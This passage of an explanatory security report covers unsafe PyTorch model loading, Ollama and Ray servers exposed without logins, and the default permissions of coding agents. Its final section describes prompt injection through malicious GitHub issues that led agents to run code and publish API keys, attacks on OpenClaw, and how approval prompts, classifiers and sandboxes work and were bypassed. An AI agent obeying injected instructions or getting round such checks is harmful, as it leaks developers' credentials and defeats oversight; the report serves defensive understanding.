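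The other vulnerability, CVE-2026-24747, was in how the filter handled instructions that it allowed. One pickle instruction adds an entry to a dictionary (a lookup table), but the filter did not check that the object receiving the entry was a dictionary. It also did not check that a file held as much data as it declared. According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), an attacker could use these mistakes to corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. OSV lists the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10.

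PyTorch (2026) released the repaired version, 2.10, on 21 January 2026, and OSV (2026) dates the advisory to six days later, a much shorter wait than in 2025. But a fix in PyTorch doesn't reach everyone at once, because Linux distributions package their own copies of the library. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the copies in two of its releases as vulnerable. In April 2026, Cherny (2026), of the security company Cato Networks, reported another memory flaw that an attacker could reach with the filter on.

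Filters for pickle are hard to write because they have to interpret complicated instructions from a possibly hostile source. A single unguarded file type or unchecked instruction may be enough for an attack. PyTorch isn't the only project to have had an insecure filter. *PickleFuzzer* cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which 25% of the projects examined had insecure home-made filters. PyTorch now warns that its own filter doesn't prevent attacks that make a program crash or hang, and that memory corruption might still be possible.

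Despite these flaws, the filter made attacks much harder. Under the old default, an attacker only had to name a dangerous function in a model file, and no patch could help because pickle was working as designed. An attacker now has to find a mistake in PyTorch's code, which the developers can fix.

One remaining risk is that people trust the filter too much. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a survey of people who work with machine learning. Their average comfort with loading a model in Keras, another library, rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the code turned on `safe_mode`. PyTorch's `weights_only=True` raised comfort by a smaller amount. Some extra confidence is justified, but a user who feels safe may be less careful about where a file comes from.

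### A format without instructions

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022, shortly before PyTorch released its filter. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header. The header is structured text, limited to 100 MB, that lists each block of weights with details such as its name and the type of number it contains. The rest of the file is the weights.

The safetensors layout has no way to name a function or call one. If an attacker wrote a command among the weights, the loader would read it as numbers. Checking the file is also simple. A block of 10 rows and 100 columns of four-byte numbers, for example, must be exactly 4,000 bytes long. A pickle file is harder to check because its loader follows a series of steps, each of which can change what the next one does.

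Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library in 2023. According to EleutherAI, the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They did find missing checks that allowed polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once and could look harmless to one program and dangerous to another, and the maintainers fixed this. An audit can't prove that no flaws remain, but auditors have far less to examine in a format this simple. The library is also written in Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors behind flaws like CVE-2026-24747.

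EleutherAI reported that safetensors files loaded around 100 times faster on a CPU, and that programs could read one part of a model without loading the rest. These advantages gave developers a reason to switch even if they weren't thinking about security. *CryptoTensors* (2025) calls safetensors one of the most popular formats for large language models, and Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes it as the default for sharing models on the company's site.

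Developers were slower to convert old models to safetensors. Hugging Face offers a tool that converts a PyTorch model and sends the repository's owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore. Anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model. Casey and colleagues collected 43,596 of these pull requests and found that most developers ignored them. Even when an owner accepts one, the pickle file often stays in the repository for people with older software.

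Conversion has its own risks, because the converter must open the pickle file and users must trust its output. The Hacker News' *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* (February 2024) reported that researchers had found a way to compromise Hugging Face's conversion service and hijack the models that users submitted to it.

Unlike pickle, safetensors can't store a model's structure, only its weights, so the program that uses the weights has to come from somewhere else. Usually that is a well-known library, but some developers put their own code in the repository next to the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines such code, which can run while a model is loading. Untrusted code is as dangerous beside a safetensors file as inside a pickle file, although it is easier to notice and read.

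PyTorch's developers have started to restrict this route too. The `torch.hub.load` function downloads a model along with the code in its repository. Through version 2.10, it only displayed a warning before running code from an unfamiliar source. Version 2.11 asks the user to confirm first, according to PyTorch's release notes.

On 8 April 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts PyTorch. Hugging Face handed over the project's trademark, code repository and governance, but its two main developers still lead the daily work. Nothing changed immediately for most users. More importantly, the safetensors and PyTorch teams are working towards using the format inside PyTorch.

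They have not finished that work. The documentation for PyTorch 2.13, released in mid-2026, still describes pickle as the default for `torch.save`, the function that writes model files. A summer update on safetensors in PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* covers speed and support for new Python versions but doesn't mention a new default for saving. PyTorch therefore still saves models by default in a format that it treats as untrusted when loading.

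### Filtering the old format or replacing it

Safetensors is the more secure design because its loader has no dangerous instructions to filter out. But publishing legitimate models in safetensors doesn't protect users from malicious ones, because an attacker can use any format that the victim's software will open, and will use pickle for as long as that works. Users get the full benefit of safetensors only if their software also refuses or filters pickle files.

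The filter works on files that already exist, including the many whose owners will never convert them. Its weaknesses are the flaws described above and the number of harmless models it refuses. Safetensors helps with the refusals, because nobody has to turn off the protection to load a model that has moved to the new format. The two approaches work best together, because the filter covers old files while safetensors makes them less common.

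PyTorch's developers could eventually make safe loading the only option, provided users could still do nearly all of their legitimate work. A rough calculation suggests that for new models they could. If the filter refused models in 15.4% of the 929 new repositories with pickle files, as it did among the older pickle-only ones, it would affect about 143 repositories, or 1.4% of the 10,023. The true share could be higher or lower, because the two samples differ and some of the new repositories also have safetensors copies.

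Old models are harder to convert because some have millions of downloads and no maintainer who will do it. PyTorch's developers could move unrestricted loading out of `torch.load` and into a separate conversion tool that runs in a sandbox. A user would open an old file there once and save its weights as safetensors. Any hidden command would run inside the sandbox, where it could do little damage. Libraries such as flair would have to store their extra information differently, for example as plain text that their own code reads.

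This would not make unsafe loading impossible. Library maintainers could still call Python's built-in pickle module directly, and some users would stay on an old version of PyTorch. It would therefore be better to change PyTorch's default save format before removing any loading options. If `torch.save` wrote safetensors files by default for a few years, far fewer people would have a reason to bypass the restriction.

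## Model servers left open to the internet: Ollama and Ray

A model server is a program that loads an AI model into memory and uses it to answer requests from other programs. Ollama, a popular open-source model server, lets people run language models on their own computers, so a law firm can summarise contracts without sending them to an AI company. Ray, also open source, spreads AI work such as training over many machines. For years neither had a built-in login, because their makers relied on the surrounding network to keep strangers out, but tens of thousands of copies ended up on the open internet.

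### Which addresses a server listens on

A computer usually has several network addresses, and a server can listen on one or all of them. The address 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, always means the computer itself, so a server that listens only there accepts requests only from programs on the same machine. The address 0.0.0.0 stands for every address the computer has. A server that listens on it will answer anyone on the same office network, and anyone on the internet if no firewall or home router blocks the connection.

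The address Ollama listens on by default depends on how the user installed it, and reports of it conflict. According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from a data security company, Ollama listens on every address. Ollama's own documentation gives the default as 127.0.0.1, on port 11434 (a port number tells the computer which program a request is for).

An ordinary installation listens only on localhost, as documented. But many people run Ollama in a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs and isolates it from the rest of the computer. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports that in Docker the server listens on 0.0.0.0 by default and runs with full administrator rights. If it listened only on localhost, the computer outside the container couldn't reach it, because localhost inside a container means the container itself.

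This would be harmless if the container stayed private, but the command in Ollama's Docker instructions publishes port 11434 without naming an address. Docker warns that publishing a port this way is "insecure by default" because the outside world can reach it too. Writing `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` instead of `-p 11434:11434` would limit access to the computer that runs the container. Cyera's description is therefore correct for the official container command but not for the ordinary installation.

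### How one setting opens the server

In an ordinary Ollama installation, the only protection is the address the server listens on. Suppose a researcher runs Ollama on a desktop and wants to use it from her laptop. The desktop refuses the connection, so she looks up the problem and learns that she has to set the variable `OLLAMA_HOST` to 0.0.0.0. centron's *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026) explains that this one change puts a server with no login on the network. Her laptop can now connect, but she sees no sign that other people's computers can too.

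The instructions a user is likely to find don't help much. Ollama's documentation uses `OLLAMA_HOST=0.0.0.0` as its example of how to set a variable on Linux, and its answer on exposing Ollama to a network doesn't mention that Ollama has no login. Drupal's *How to set up a provider*, a guide for people who build websites, tells them to open the port in the firewall and then serve Ollama on 0.0.0.0. Ollama's documentation also shows how to connect it to a tunnelling service such as ngrok, which gives a local program a public address. Ollama still listens only on localhost in that setup, but outsiders can reach it through the tunnel.

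LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* reports that anyone who reaches an open server can list its models, run them at the owner's expense and copy them, including models the owner has spent months adapting. The missing login also makes Ollama's other flaws easier to exploit, because strangers can reach them. In June 2024, The Hacker News (2024) reported on CVE-2024-37032, a flaw that let an attacker run code on an Ollama server. Wiz had found more than 1,000 unprotected servers at the time. In February 2026, about 1,000 of the open servers that LeakIX found were still running vulnerable versions.

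Users have asked Ollama's maintainers for a login since October 2023, and several have contributed code for one. LeakIX reports that the founder turned down a working version in September 2024 and suggested a proxy instead, a separate program that sits in front of Ollama and can check passwords. He later explained that users need many kinds of login and that existing proxies already provide them.

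Relying on a proxy to control access is sensible for a company that already runs one in front of everything else, but it is too much to expect of a researcher with a laptop. The sample proxy configuration in Ollama's documentation forwards every request without requiring a password, so someone could follow the documentation exactly and still have an open server.

Database makers faced the same problem. LeakIX notes that Redis shipped with no login and listened on every address until attackers had compromised thousands of installations. In 2016 its developers added a protected mode that refuses outside connections until the administrator configures them. MongoDB's developers changed its defaults after attackers wiped more than 27,000 databases in January 2017 and demanded ransoms.

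Ollama's maintainers could do something similar by requiring a password only when the server listens beyond localhost. People who use it on one machine would notice no difference, and the researcher would have to type a password into her laptop once. The rule wouldn't protect servers exposed through a tunnel, because the tunnel's requests arrive from the same computer, so only a login that is always on would cover them.

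### What the scans counted

Three organisations have published counts of Ollama servers on the internet, ranging from about 12,000 to 300,000. They measured different things.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, ran the longest scan with the internet-scanning company Censys and reported it in *Silent Brothers*. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 different servers in 130 countries. They saw 36% of the servers only once, while about 23,000 (13%) appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of the sightings.

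The total of 175,108 covers every server open at some point in almost ten months. It may count some computers more than once, since home internet providers often change their customers' addresses. LeakIX's scanner found 12,269 servers open at about the same time in February 2026, counting only those that answered without a login.

Two such counts can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 12,000 servers are always open, and 500 new ones open each day and close before the next. A scan on any one day would find 12,500 servers, while a scan lasting 293 days would find 158,500. The two published counts are therefore compatible, although LeakIX's scanner probably missed some servers.

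Cyera's figure of about 300,000 servers is the hardest to interpret because its advisory does not explain how they were counted. Cyera's technical report, reposted in GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), describes a flaw "potentially impacting" 300,000 servers, while the advisory says that 300,000 are exposed and The Hacker News (2026) reports "over 300,000". Ollama's maintainers had fixed the flaw by then, so some exposed servers were probably no longer vulnerable. The figure suggests that exposure is widespread, but not that it grew from 175,000 to 300,000.

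The scans also differ on who runs these servers. LeakIX argues that they are not hobbyists' machines, because the networks with the most open servers belong to cloud and hosting companies. But the four networks it names hold only about a third of the servers, 4,097 of 12,269. SentinelLABS found 56% of its servers on networks of internet access providers, which include home connections. Under a broader grouping, only 32% were on telecom and residential networks, and another 32% were with the largest cloud companies. This matters for any clean-up because a cloud company can contact a customer or shut down a server, while the owner of a machine on a home network may be impossible to identify.

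SentinelLABS also found that more than 48% of the servers advertised tool calling, which lets a model request actions from other software, such as searching files. This figure probably overstates the danger, because a model can support tool calling on a server whose owner may not have connected any tools.

These scans can't show how often Ollama's default fails. They can't detect servers that stayed on localhost, so nobody knows what share of users the 12,269 or the 175,108 represent. The counts also don't separate people who changed `OLLAMA_HOST` from people who ran the official container command without changing anything.

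### A memory leak that users didn't hear about

On 2 February 2026, Dor Attias, a researcher at Cyera, reported a serious flaw to Ollama's maintainers. Ollama did not check whether a model file held as much data as it declared, a kind of check that is simple in safetensors. Cyera describes an attack that takes three requests and needs no password.

The attacker first uploads a file in GGUF, a common format for model weights, that declares far more numbers than it contains. A second request tells Ollama to create a new model from this file. Ollama reads past the end of the data and copies whatever comes next in the computer's memory into the new model. The attacker then uses Ollama's feature for publishing models to send the new model to their own server. The stolen memory can contain other people's conversations and environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and API keys.

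According to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, the maintainers acknowledged the flaw on 25 February, 23 days after the report, and shared a fix. They asked Attias to request a CVE record himself. The next day he warned them that releasing a fix without a security notice would leave the people who run Ollama exposed.

Attias asked MITRE, the CVE authority of last resort, for a CVE number on 2 March and again on 26 March, and got no reply. On 26 April he asked Echo, a company that can also issue CVE numbers. Echo assigned CVE-2026-7482 two days later and published it on 1 May. Cyera published its advisory on 5 May.

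The fix was therefore available for 65 days before the CVE record was published. Security teams often rely on these records to learn which of their programs need urgent updates. Meanwhile, attackers could have worked out the flaw from the repaired code, which was already public, as with the first PyTorch filter flaw.

The delay was probably longest for the servers at greatest risk. On macOS and Windows, Ollama downloads updates automatically and the user only has to restart it. On Linux, which most cloud servers run, the user has to rerun the installation script, or pull a new image if Ollama runs in a container. An administrator with a working server has little reason to update it without hearing of a security problem.

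According to LeakIX, Ollama doesn't log requests by default, so owners can't easily find out whether somebody used the flaw. Cyera advises anyone whose server was open to assume that secrets in its memory may have leaked and to replace them. On 7 May, ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, told users to update to version 0.17.1 immediately in its notice *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026).

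Ollama's maintainers fixed the vulnerability quickly. They could have avoided most of the harm from the delay in disclosure by publishing an advisory with the new version, even without a CVE number. MITRE made the situation worse by not responding.

### Ray and the disputed vulnerability

Everyone agreed that CVE-2026-7482 was a bug in Ollama, but people disputed whether Ray had anything to fix. Ray runs its users' programs on a cluster, a group of machines that work together. Its dashboard, a web page for managing the cluster, also accepts these programs. Until late 2025, the dashboard had no login and would run code from anyone who could reach it.

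In November 2023, security researchers published five CVE records about Ray. Anyscale, which develops Ray, replied within days in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). Four of the problems already had fixes. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, concerned Ray's lack of a login, which the company said was not "a vulnerability, or even a bug".

Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run whatever code its users submit, so it is not improper for someone who can reach the dashboard to run code through it. The company held users responsible for keeping untrusted machines away from the cluster, as the documentation instructed. It also feared that a login would give users a false sense of security and lead them to neglect network security. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add a login in a future release as an extra layer of protection.

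INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the CVE's severity as 9.8 out of 10 and notes that the vendor considers the report irrelevant. OSV (2023) marks the CVE record as disputed.

In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over exposed Ray servers since late 2023. They used thousands of servers to steal secrets and mine cryptocurrency. Anyscale responded with a tool that helps users check whether their cluster's ports are open, according to a summary in Plushcap's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*. Anyscale did not add a login to Ray at that time.

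*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a report for Oligo, describes a second campaign that was under way in November 2025. The attackers submitted a job to an open dashboard, as any user would, and then used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on every machine in the cluster. They used no more than about 60% of the processors so that owners would be less likely to notice. Infected machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from an account on GitLab, a code-hosting site. GitLab removed the account on 5 November, and five days later the attackers were working from GitHub.

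Lumelsky and Elbaz say the number of exposed Ray servers grew from a few thousand to more than 200,000. The count comes from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and includes some honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. A caption in the same article gives the growth as tenfold, which would put the earlier number near 20,000. The size of the increase is uncertain, but the number of exposed servers didn't fall after the first attacks.

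### "Not meant to be exposed"

Anyscale's defence is partly right. It warned users in its documentation, and those who ignored the warning bear some responsibility. A login is also a weaker barrier than a closed network. Ray's current login uses a token, a long shared password that never expires and travels unencrypted over ordinary connections.

A login would have to make users much more careless to be worse than no login, though the survey about loading Keras models suggests that the fear of false security has some basis. If a login doubled the number of clusters exposed to the internet, attackers would need the tokens for more than half of them to control more clusters than they could without a login. In the 2025 campaign, attackers sent jobs to dashboards that required no password, and a token would have blocked those jobs.

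More seriously for the defence, some people followed the advice and were still vulnerable. Writing for Anyscale, Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* how a malicious web page could reach a copy of Ray on a developer's laptop.

Ray tried to reject requests from web browsers by checking the User-Agent header, which identifies the browser, but scripts in Firefox and Safari can change that header. The attacker combined this with DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat the attacker's website and a program on localhost as the same site. The attacker could then run commands on the laptop of a developer who opened the page or merely saw a malicious advert. The attack went through the developer's browser, so it worked even though the laptop was not directly open to the internet.

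Anyscale fixed this flaw in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025. On 17 August 2026, CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it. In February 2026, OSV (2026) recorded another flaw that let a web page delete jobs, again partly because the relevant functions needed no login by default.

Ray was "not meant to be exposed," but after March 2024 Anyscale knew that thousands of people were exposing it. The browser attack showed that even careful users couldn't always keep strangers out. It would have been reasonable for Anyscale to add the promised login at that point. Saglam now recommends a login as "a direct and effective control" against browser attacks, to be used alongside a closed network.

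### Ray's login becomes the default

Ray gained token authentication two years after Anyscale promised a login. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called the feature "opt-out", but in version 2.52.0 it was opt-in, off unless the user set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`. A CVE record for that default, CVE-2025-34351, appeared the day after the release (GCVE, 2025). The security firm VulnCheck rated its severity 9.3 in *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*.

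Anyscale changed the default in stages during 2026. From version 2.59, a Python script that starts Ray on one machine automatically creates a login token and reuses it later. But the command `ray start --head`, which starts Ray on the main machine of a cluster, turns on the login only if a token already exists. Otherwise it displays a warning and starts a cluster that requires no login.

According to Ray's development documentation from November 2026, the same command will not start without a token in version 2.61, and every machine in a cluster will need a copy of the token. Users will still be able to opt out by setting `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled` on each machine, but Ray will then log a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it.

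The staged change gave users time to prepare, which they needed because copying a token to dozens of machines takes more work than creating one on a laptop. Red Hat, which sells a platform for running AI software, instead made its platform enforce the controlled network around Ray clusters by default. Anyscale asks other users in its documentation to set up this protection themselves.

### When a design choice is a vulnerability

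The CVE rules on insecure defaults can support either side of the Ray dispute, because Ray's default settings were open to direct attack but Anyscale had documented them. SentinelOne sides with the researchers and says the root cause of CVE-2023-48022 was the decision to ship Ray without a login.

Ollama is a mixed case under the same rules. Its official container command creates an insecure default, because the user has changed nothing. The researcher who set `OLLAMA_HOST` did change a safe setting, but the rules excuse the maker only when the user does so knowingly. She probably didn't know the risk if the instructions she followed never mentioned that the server had no login.

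A CVE record normally tells users which version to install, but Lumelsky and Elbaz note that CVE-2023-48022 had no fixed version, so each administrator had to secure their own network. An insecure design should count as a vulnerability when the maker can remove most of the risk without stopping people's legitimate work. Ray's own automatic tokens show that it met that test, and Ollama's missing login probably does too.

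## Coding agents run with the settings they ship with

Ray runs whatever code its users submit, while a coding agent runs code it has written, often on the computer of the developer who asked for help. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that turns the model's output into actions such as editing a file, running a command or fetching a web page. The harness returns each result to the model, which then chooses the next action. A developer might ask for a bug fix and come back ten minutes later to find that the agent has changed three files and tested them.

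Unless something restricts them, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI can do almost anything on a computer that their user can do. An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to make an agent delete the developer's work or steal passwords.

### Where the protections sit

Makers can restrict an agent with approval prompts, a sandbox, and limits on access to the network and to secrets such as passwords and API keys. An approval prompt pauses the agent until the user agrees to an action, while a sandbox lets the agent act within set limits. Network limits make it harder for an attacker to send stolen data off the computer.

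Suppose a developer approves a command called `run-tests`, but an attacker has altered the test files to also upload the developer's keys. The approval doesn't help, because the command's name doesn't reveal the upload. A sandbox with no network access would block the upload.

The harness and the operating system enforce these limits, so the limits still hold if a prompt injection fools the model. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions to the model affect what it tries to do but not what Claude Code allows.

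### What the three agents allow by default

The table shows each agent's default settings when a developer installs it and starts it in a terminal. The defaults for Claude Code come from Anthropic's page on permission modes (as of November 2026) and its *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* (as of June). The defaults for the other agents come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (as of June) and Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* (as of August) and *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*.

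| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A second model reviews most risky actions | The user approves edits outside the project folder and commands that need the network | The user approves each action |
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On; commands can write only to the project folder and temporary folders | Off, unless the user turns off approval prompts |
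| Network | Open outside the sandbox, subject to review; inside it, each new site needs approval | Off for commands | Open, even in the default macOS sandbox |
| Secrets | Commands can read files that hold keys, even in the sandbox | The cloud version removes secrets before the agent starts work; local users can block chosen files | Google's documentation is inconsistent |
| Command that turns off approval | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | `--yolo`, which also turns off the sandbox | `--yolo`, which turns on the sandbox |

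Claude Code's default has changed the most. It used to ask the user before most actions, but since version 2.1.283 it has started interactive sessions in "auto mode" for all customers. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without asking, and a second model, the classifier, reviews most other actions. By default, the classifier blocks many actions, including running downloaded code, sending sensitive data to outside services and mass deletion in cloud storage.

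Anthropic designed the classifier to be hard to trick. It receives the user's messages and the agent's planned actions, but not the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read, so a prompt injection in them can't reach it directly. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

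Codex relies more on the sandbox. It edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but asks before going further. Some folders that hold its settings stay read-only, so a hijacked agent can't loosen those settings. Its web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages, which gives an attacker fewer chances to feed it a malicious page. According to OpenAI, local users can also block it from reading files that hold secrets, but they have to set this up.

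Gemini CLI's defaults are harder to establish. One of its protections asks the user to approve a project folder. Until the user does, Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings, doesn't connect to outside tools and always asks before acting. Google's configuration reference lists this protection as on, but Google's *Trusted Folders* describes it as off by default. The reference also describes automatic removal of secrets from the information that commands receive, but lists that setting as off. A security team deciding whether to allow the tool would have to test it.

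Fewer people now depend on these defaults. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, individual subscribers lost access to Gemini CLI on 18 June 2026 and can move to Google's Antigravity products. Gemini CLI remains available through paid API keys (Google, 2026).

### Who can turn the protections off

Users of all three agents can turn off approval prompts with a single command, unless an administrator has blocked it. The makers differ in how much they warn the user. The first time someone starts an interactive Claude Code session without approval prompts, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what happens. The answer is saved, so the dialog doesn't normally appear again, and it never appears in automated runs. Anthropic says to use this mode only in isolated environments without internet access. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in this mode with full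 administrator rights, except inside a recognised sandbox.

Even in this mode, Claude Code asks before deleting a home directory or another critical folder. Users can remove that prompt too by setting the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. The name is a good warning, but the variable also shows how settings accumulate, since Anthropic now has to maintain and test a separate setting for this one prompt.

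OpenAI labels its equivalent "not recommended" and an elevated risk. The full name, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, makes the danger clear, but most people will presumably type the short form, `--yolo`. Google's Gemini CLI uses the same short name, but its design is safer because it turns the sandbox on by default when the user turns the prompts off.

A project that a developer downloads can also contain settings, which an attacker could have written. Claude Code therefore ignores a project's settings file if it would turn off approval prompts or turn on auto mode. In Gemini CLI, only a command, not a settings file, can turn off all the prompts. Its dialog that asks the user to trust a folder also points out settings that would disable the sandbox.

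Administrators can take these choices away from their staff. Anthropic lets them disable the bypass mode, require the sandbox and stop Claude Code from starting without it. Without that last setting, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without sandboxing if the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux package is missing. Even in the strict configuration, developers can still add to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox.

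OpenAI applies such controls to its own staff. Its rules for internal use of Codex allow only the sandboxed modes and require the agent to get approval before contacting unfamiliar websites.

### What happened in the makers' own repositories

Approval prompts are of little use when nobody is there to answer them. Many software projects now run coding agents automatically, for instance to sort the issues (bug reports) that anyone can file on GitHub. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested how the three makers did this in their own public repositories. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he used their default configurations, except for Google, where he used one that its documentation recommends for untrusted input.

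Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, reports that a single malicious issue could start an attack. Novee showed that an outsider could run code on the machines that handled the issues and steal API keys and other credentials. Some of these credentials might have let an attacker tamper with software that many people install.

Meged used prompt injection to deliver the attacks, but he says the vulnerabilities are in the harnesses. One part of a harness classified something as safe, and a later part relied on that classification where it no longer held. For example, a project might let its agent read any file in its workspace, since reading changes nothing, and also let it reply to bug reports, since that is its job. If a bug report contained a hidden instruction to quote a file that holds a key, the agent could publish the key while following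 both rules.

The makers responded differently:

- **Anthropic** issued several patches, paid Meged a bounty in each round and eventually assigned CVE-2026-54316.
- **Google** gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. Gemini CLI had failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set. Google changed which inputs the program trusts in automated runs, even though this broke existing set-ups, and called the change an update to its trust model.
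- **OpenAI** had a workflow in which one run of the agent could leave instructions in a file that the next run trusted. It separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as an untrusted input. Underhill notes that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

Meged says that each of Anthropic's fixes closed the hole he had reported, and that none was inadequate or lazy. But he could tell from each patch where Anthropic now drew the line between safe and unsafe, so he knew where to look next. By the last round he could recover secrets without connecting to an outside server, writing a file or leaving a log entry. The patches made his attacks harder to detect, probably because they had removed the more obvious routes.

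A patch works well when one piece of code is wrong, as with the PyTorch filter that failed to check one type of file. Here, the mistake was assuming that an approval given at one stage remains valid at the next, and fixing a single path leaves that assumption in place everywhere else. Meged recommends checking again when something uses the output, so the agent in the bug-report example would need a check on what its reply contains as well as on what it may read. He also argues that paying a bounty for each bypass wrongly suggests that the problem is solved.

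Claude Code's classifier uses both approaches. Some of its rules cover an action's later effects. For instance, it blocks a change to a project's automated pipeline if the pipeline would later send secrets somewhere new. But it also uses a long list of dangerous actions, which Anthropic has added to in successive versions. Such a list, like the scanners that search model files for known dangerous functions, can always miss an attack nobody has thought of yet.

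Novee builds automated security testing tools, so it benefits from attention to findings like these. But the makers' responses suggest that the findings were real, since Anthropic paid for them and Google chose the highest possible score. The tests covered automated workflows that read text from strangers, so they don't show that a developer who watches an agent work on a private project runs the same risk.

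Claude Code now starts automated runs in its manual mode if nobody has chosen another, and denies any action that would need approval. This is a safe default, but it will break some workflows. Their owners then have to decide which actions to allow, and the quickest fix may be to allow too much, as some library maintainers did with PyTorch's filter.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. It can browse the web, manage files and run code, and users can extend it with add-ons called skills. Ristig and Hill (2026) report in their IBM article, *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks*, that OpenClaw became the most-starred project on GitHub within weeks of its launch. Many of its users did not fully understand what such broad access meant.

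Security researchers warned that OpenClaw had a "lethal trifecta": it had access to private data, read content from untrusted sources and could send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data through prompt injection. Codex by default keeps commands off the network, which removes most of its ability to send information out, whereas OpenClaw had all three on a machine that might also hold the owner's email and saved passwords.

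A vulnerability called ClawJacked let a malicious website reach a copy of OpenClaw on a visitor's computer, try passwords until one worked and take control of the agent. As in the browser attack on Ray, the victim did not have to expose anything to the internet. OpenClaw's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.26, released on 26 February. Attackers also uploaded more than 1,100 malicious skills to ClawHub, the site where users share them, and some became among the most downloaded. Fixing OpenClaw's own code doesn't protect users who install these skills.

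By the time Ristig and Hill wrote, OpenClaw had published more than 255 security advisories, many of them about running commands or leaking API keys. The count reflects more than the number of flaws, because OpenClaw's popularity attracted researchers and its maintainers published the findings. Ollama's maintainers did not disclose the memory leak in time. Many of OpenClaw's flaws had no CVE number because reports arrived faster than the CVE system could process them, so some companies may never have heard of those flaws.

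### What governments advise

In May 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate, with partners from Britain, Canada and New Zealand, published guidance urging "careful adoption" of AI agents. According to TechTarget's *News brief*, the agencies warn that agents give attackers more ways in, can gradually collect more access than they need, may behave in ways nobody intended, and may leave records that make it hard to work out what happened. They strongly recommend against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems.

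This is sensible advice for a bank with an IT department, which can enforce it through the administrator settings described above. A freelance developer has no administrator, so the maker's defaults largely determine how much access the agent gets. The 2023 guidelines asked makers to explain riskier capabilities and make them opt-in. Codex does this for network access. Claude Code doesn't quite do it, since users now have to opt out of letting the agent run commands without asking a person.

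### Approval fatigue and the case for a mandatory sandbox

Anthropic had a reason to stop asking for approval, because people who see the same prompt dozens of times a day tend to approve it without reading it, a problem known as approval fatigue. Suppose an agent asks 100 times a day and one request in 5,000 is harmful. A developer would see a harmful request about once every 50 working days. Reading each request for ten seconds would take 17 minutes a day, or almost 14 hours for every harmful request, and few people would keep that up.

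Many developers run coding agents with automatic approval and very little oversight, according to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice. A default that requires approval for every action can therefore leave people less safe than one that rarely requires it, if it leads them to turn off approval prompts.

Either a classifier or a sandbox can replace most of the prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presented sandboxing as a way to let Claude work with fewer interruptions and more security. If a sandbox made 90 of the 100 daily requests unnecessary, the developer could read the other ten in under two minutes, and might do so.

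The classifier isn't subject to fatigue, but it has to predict what a command will do from the command's text and the conversation. A sandbox needs no prediction because the operating system applies the same limits whatever the command does. Codex therefore has the better default, since it ships with the sandbox on and automatic review as an option, while Claude Code does the reverse. Users would be safest with both protections on, which both products allow.

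The case against making the sandbox compulsory is that it can interfere with developers' work. Some tools don't work inside a sandbox, and installing software usually requires network access, which a sandbox can block. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, and Codex's may fail inside a Docker container that blocks the features it needs. Developers who often hit these problems could fork Codex, which is open source, and remove the sandbox.

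Most of these problems can be solved without turning the sandbox off. All three agents can ask the user to let a single blocked command run with more access. OpenAI's cloud version installs software during a set-up phase with network access, then removes the secrets and cuts off the network before the agent starts work. OpenAI's internal rules suggest that software developers can do their jobs with a compulsory sandbox, although a small firm may not have staff to maintain a list of permitted websites, as OpenAI does.

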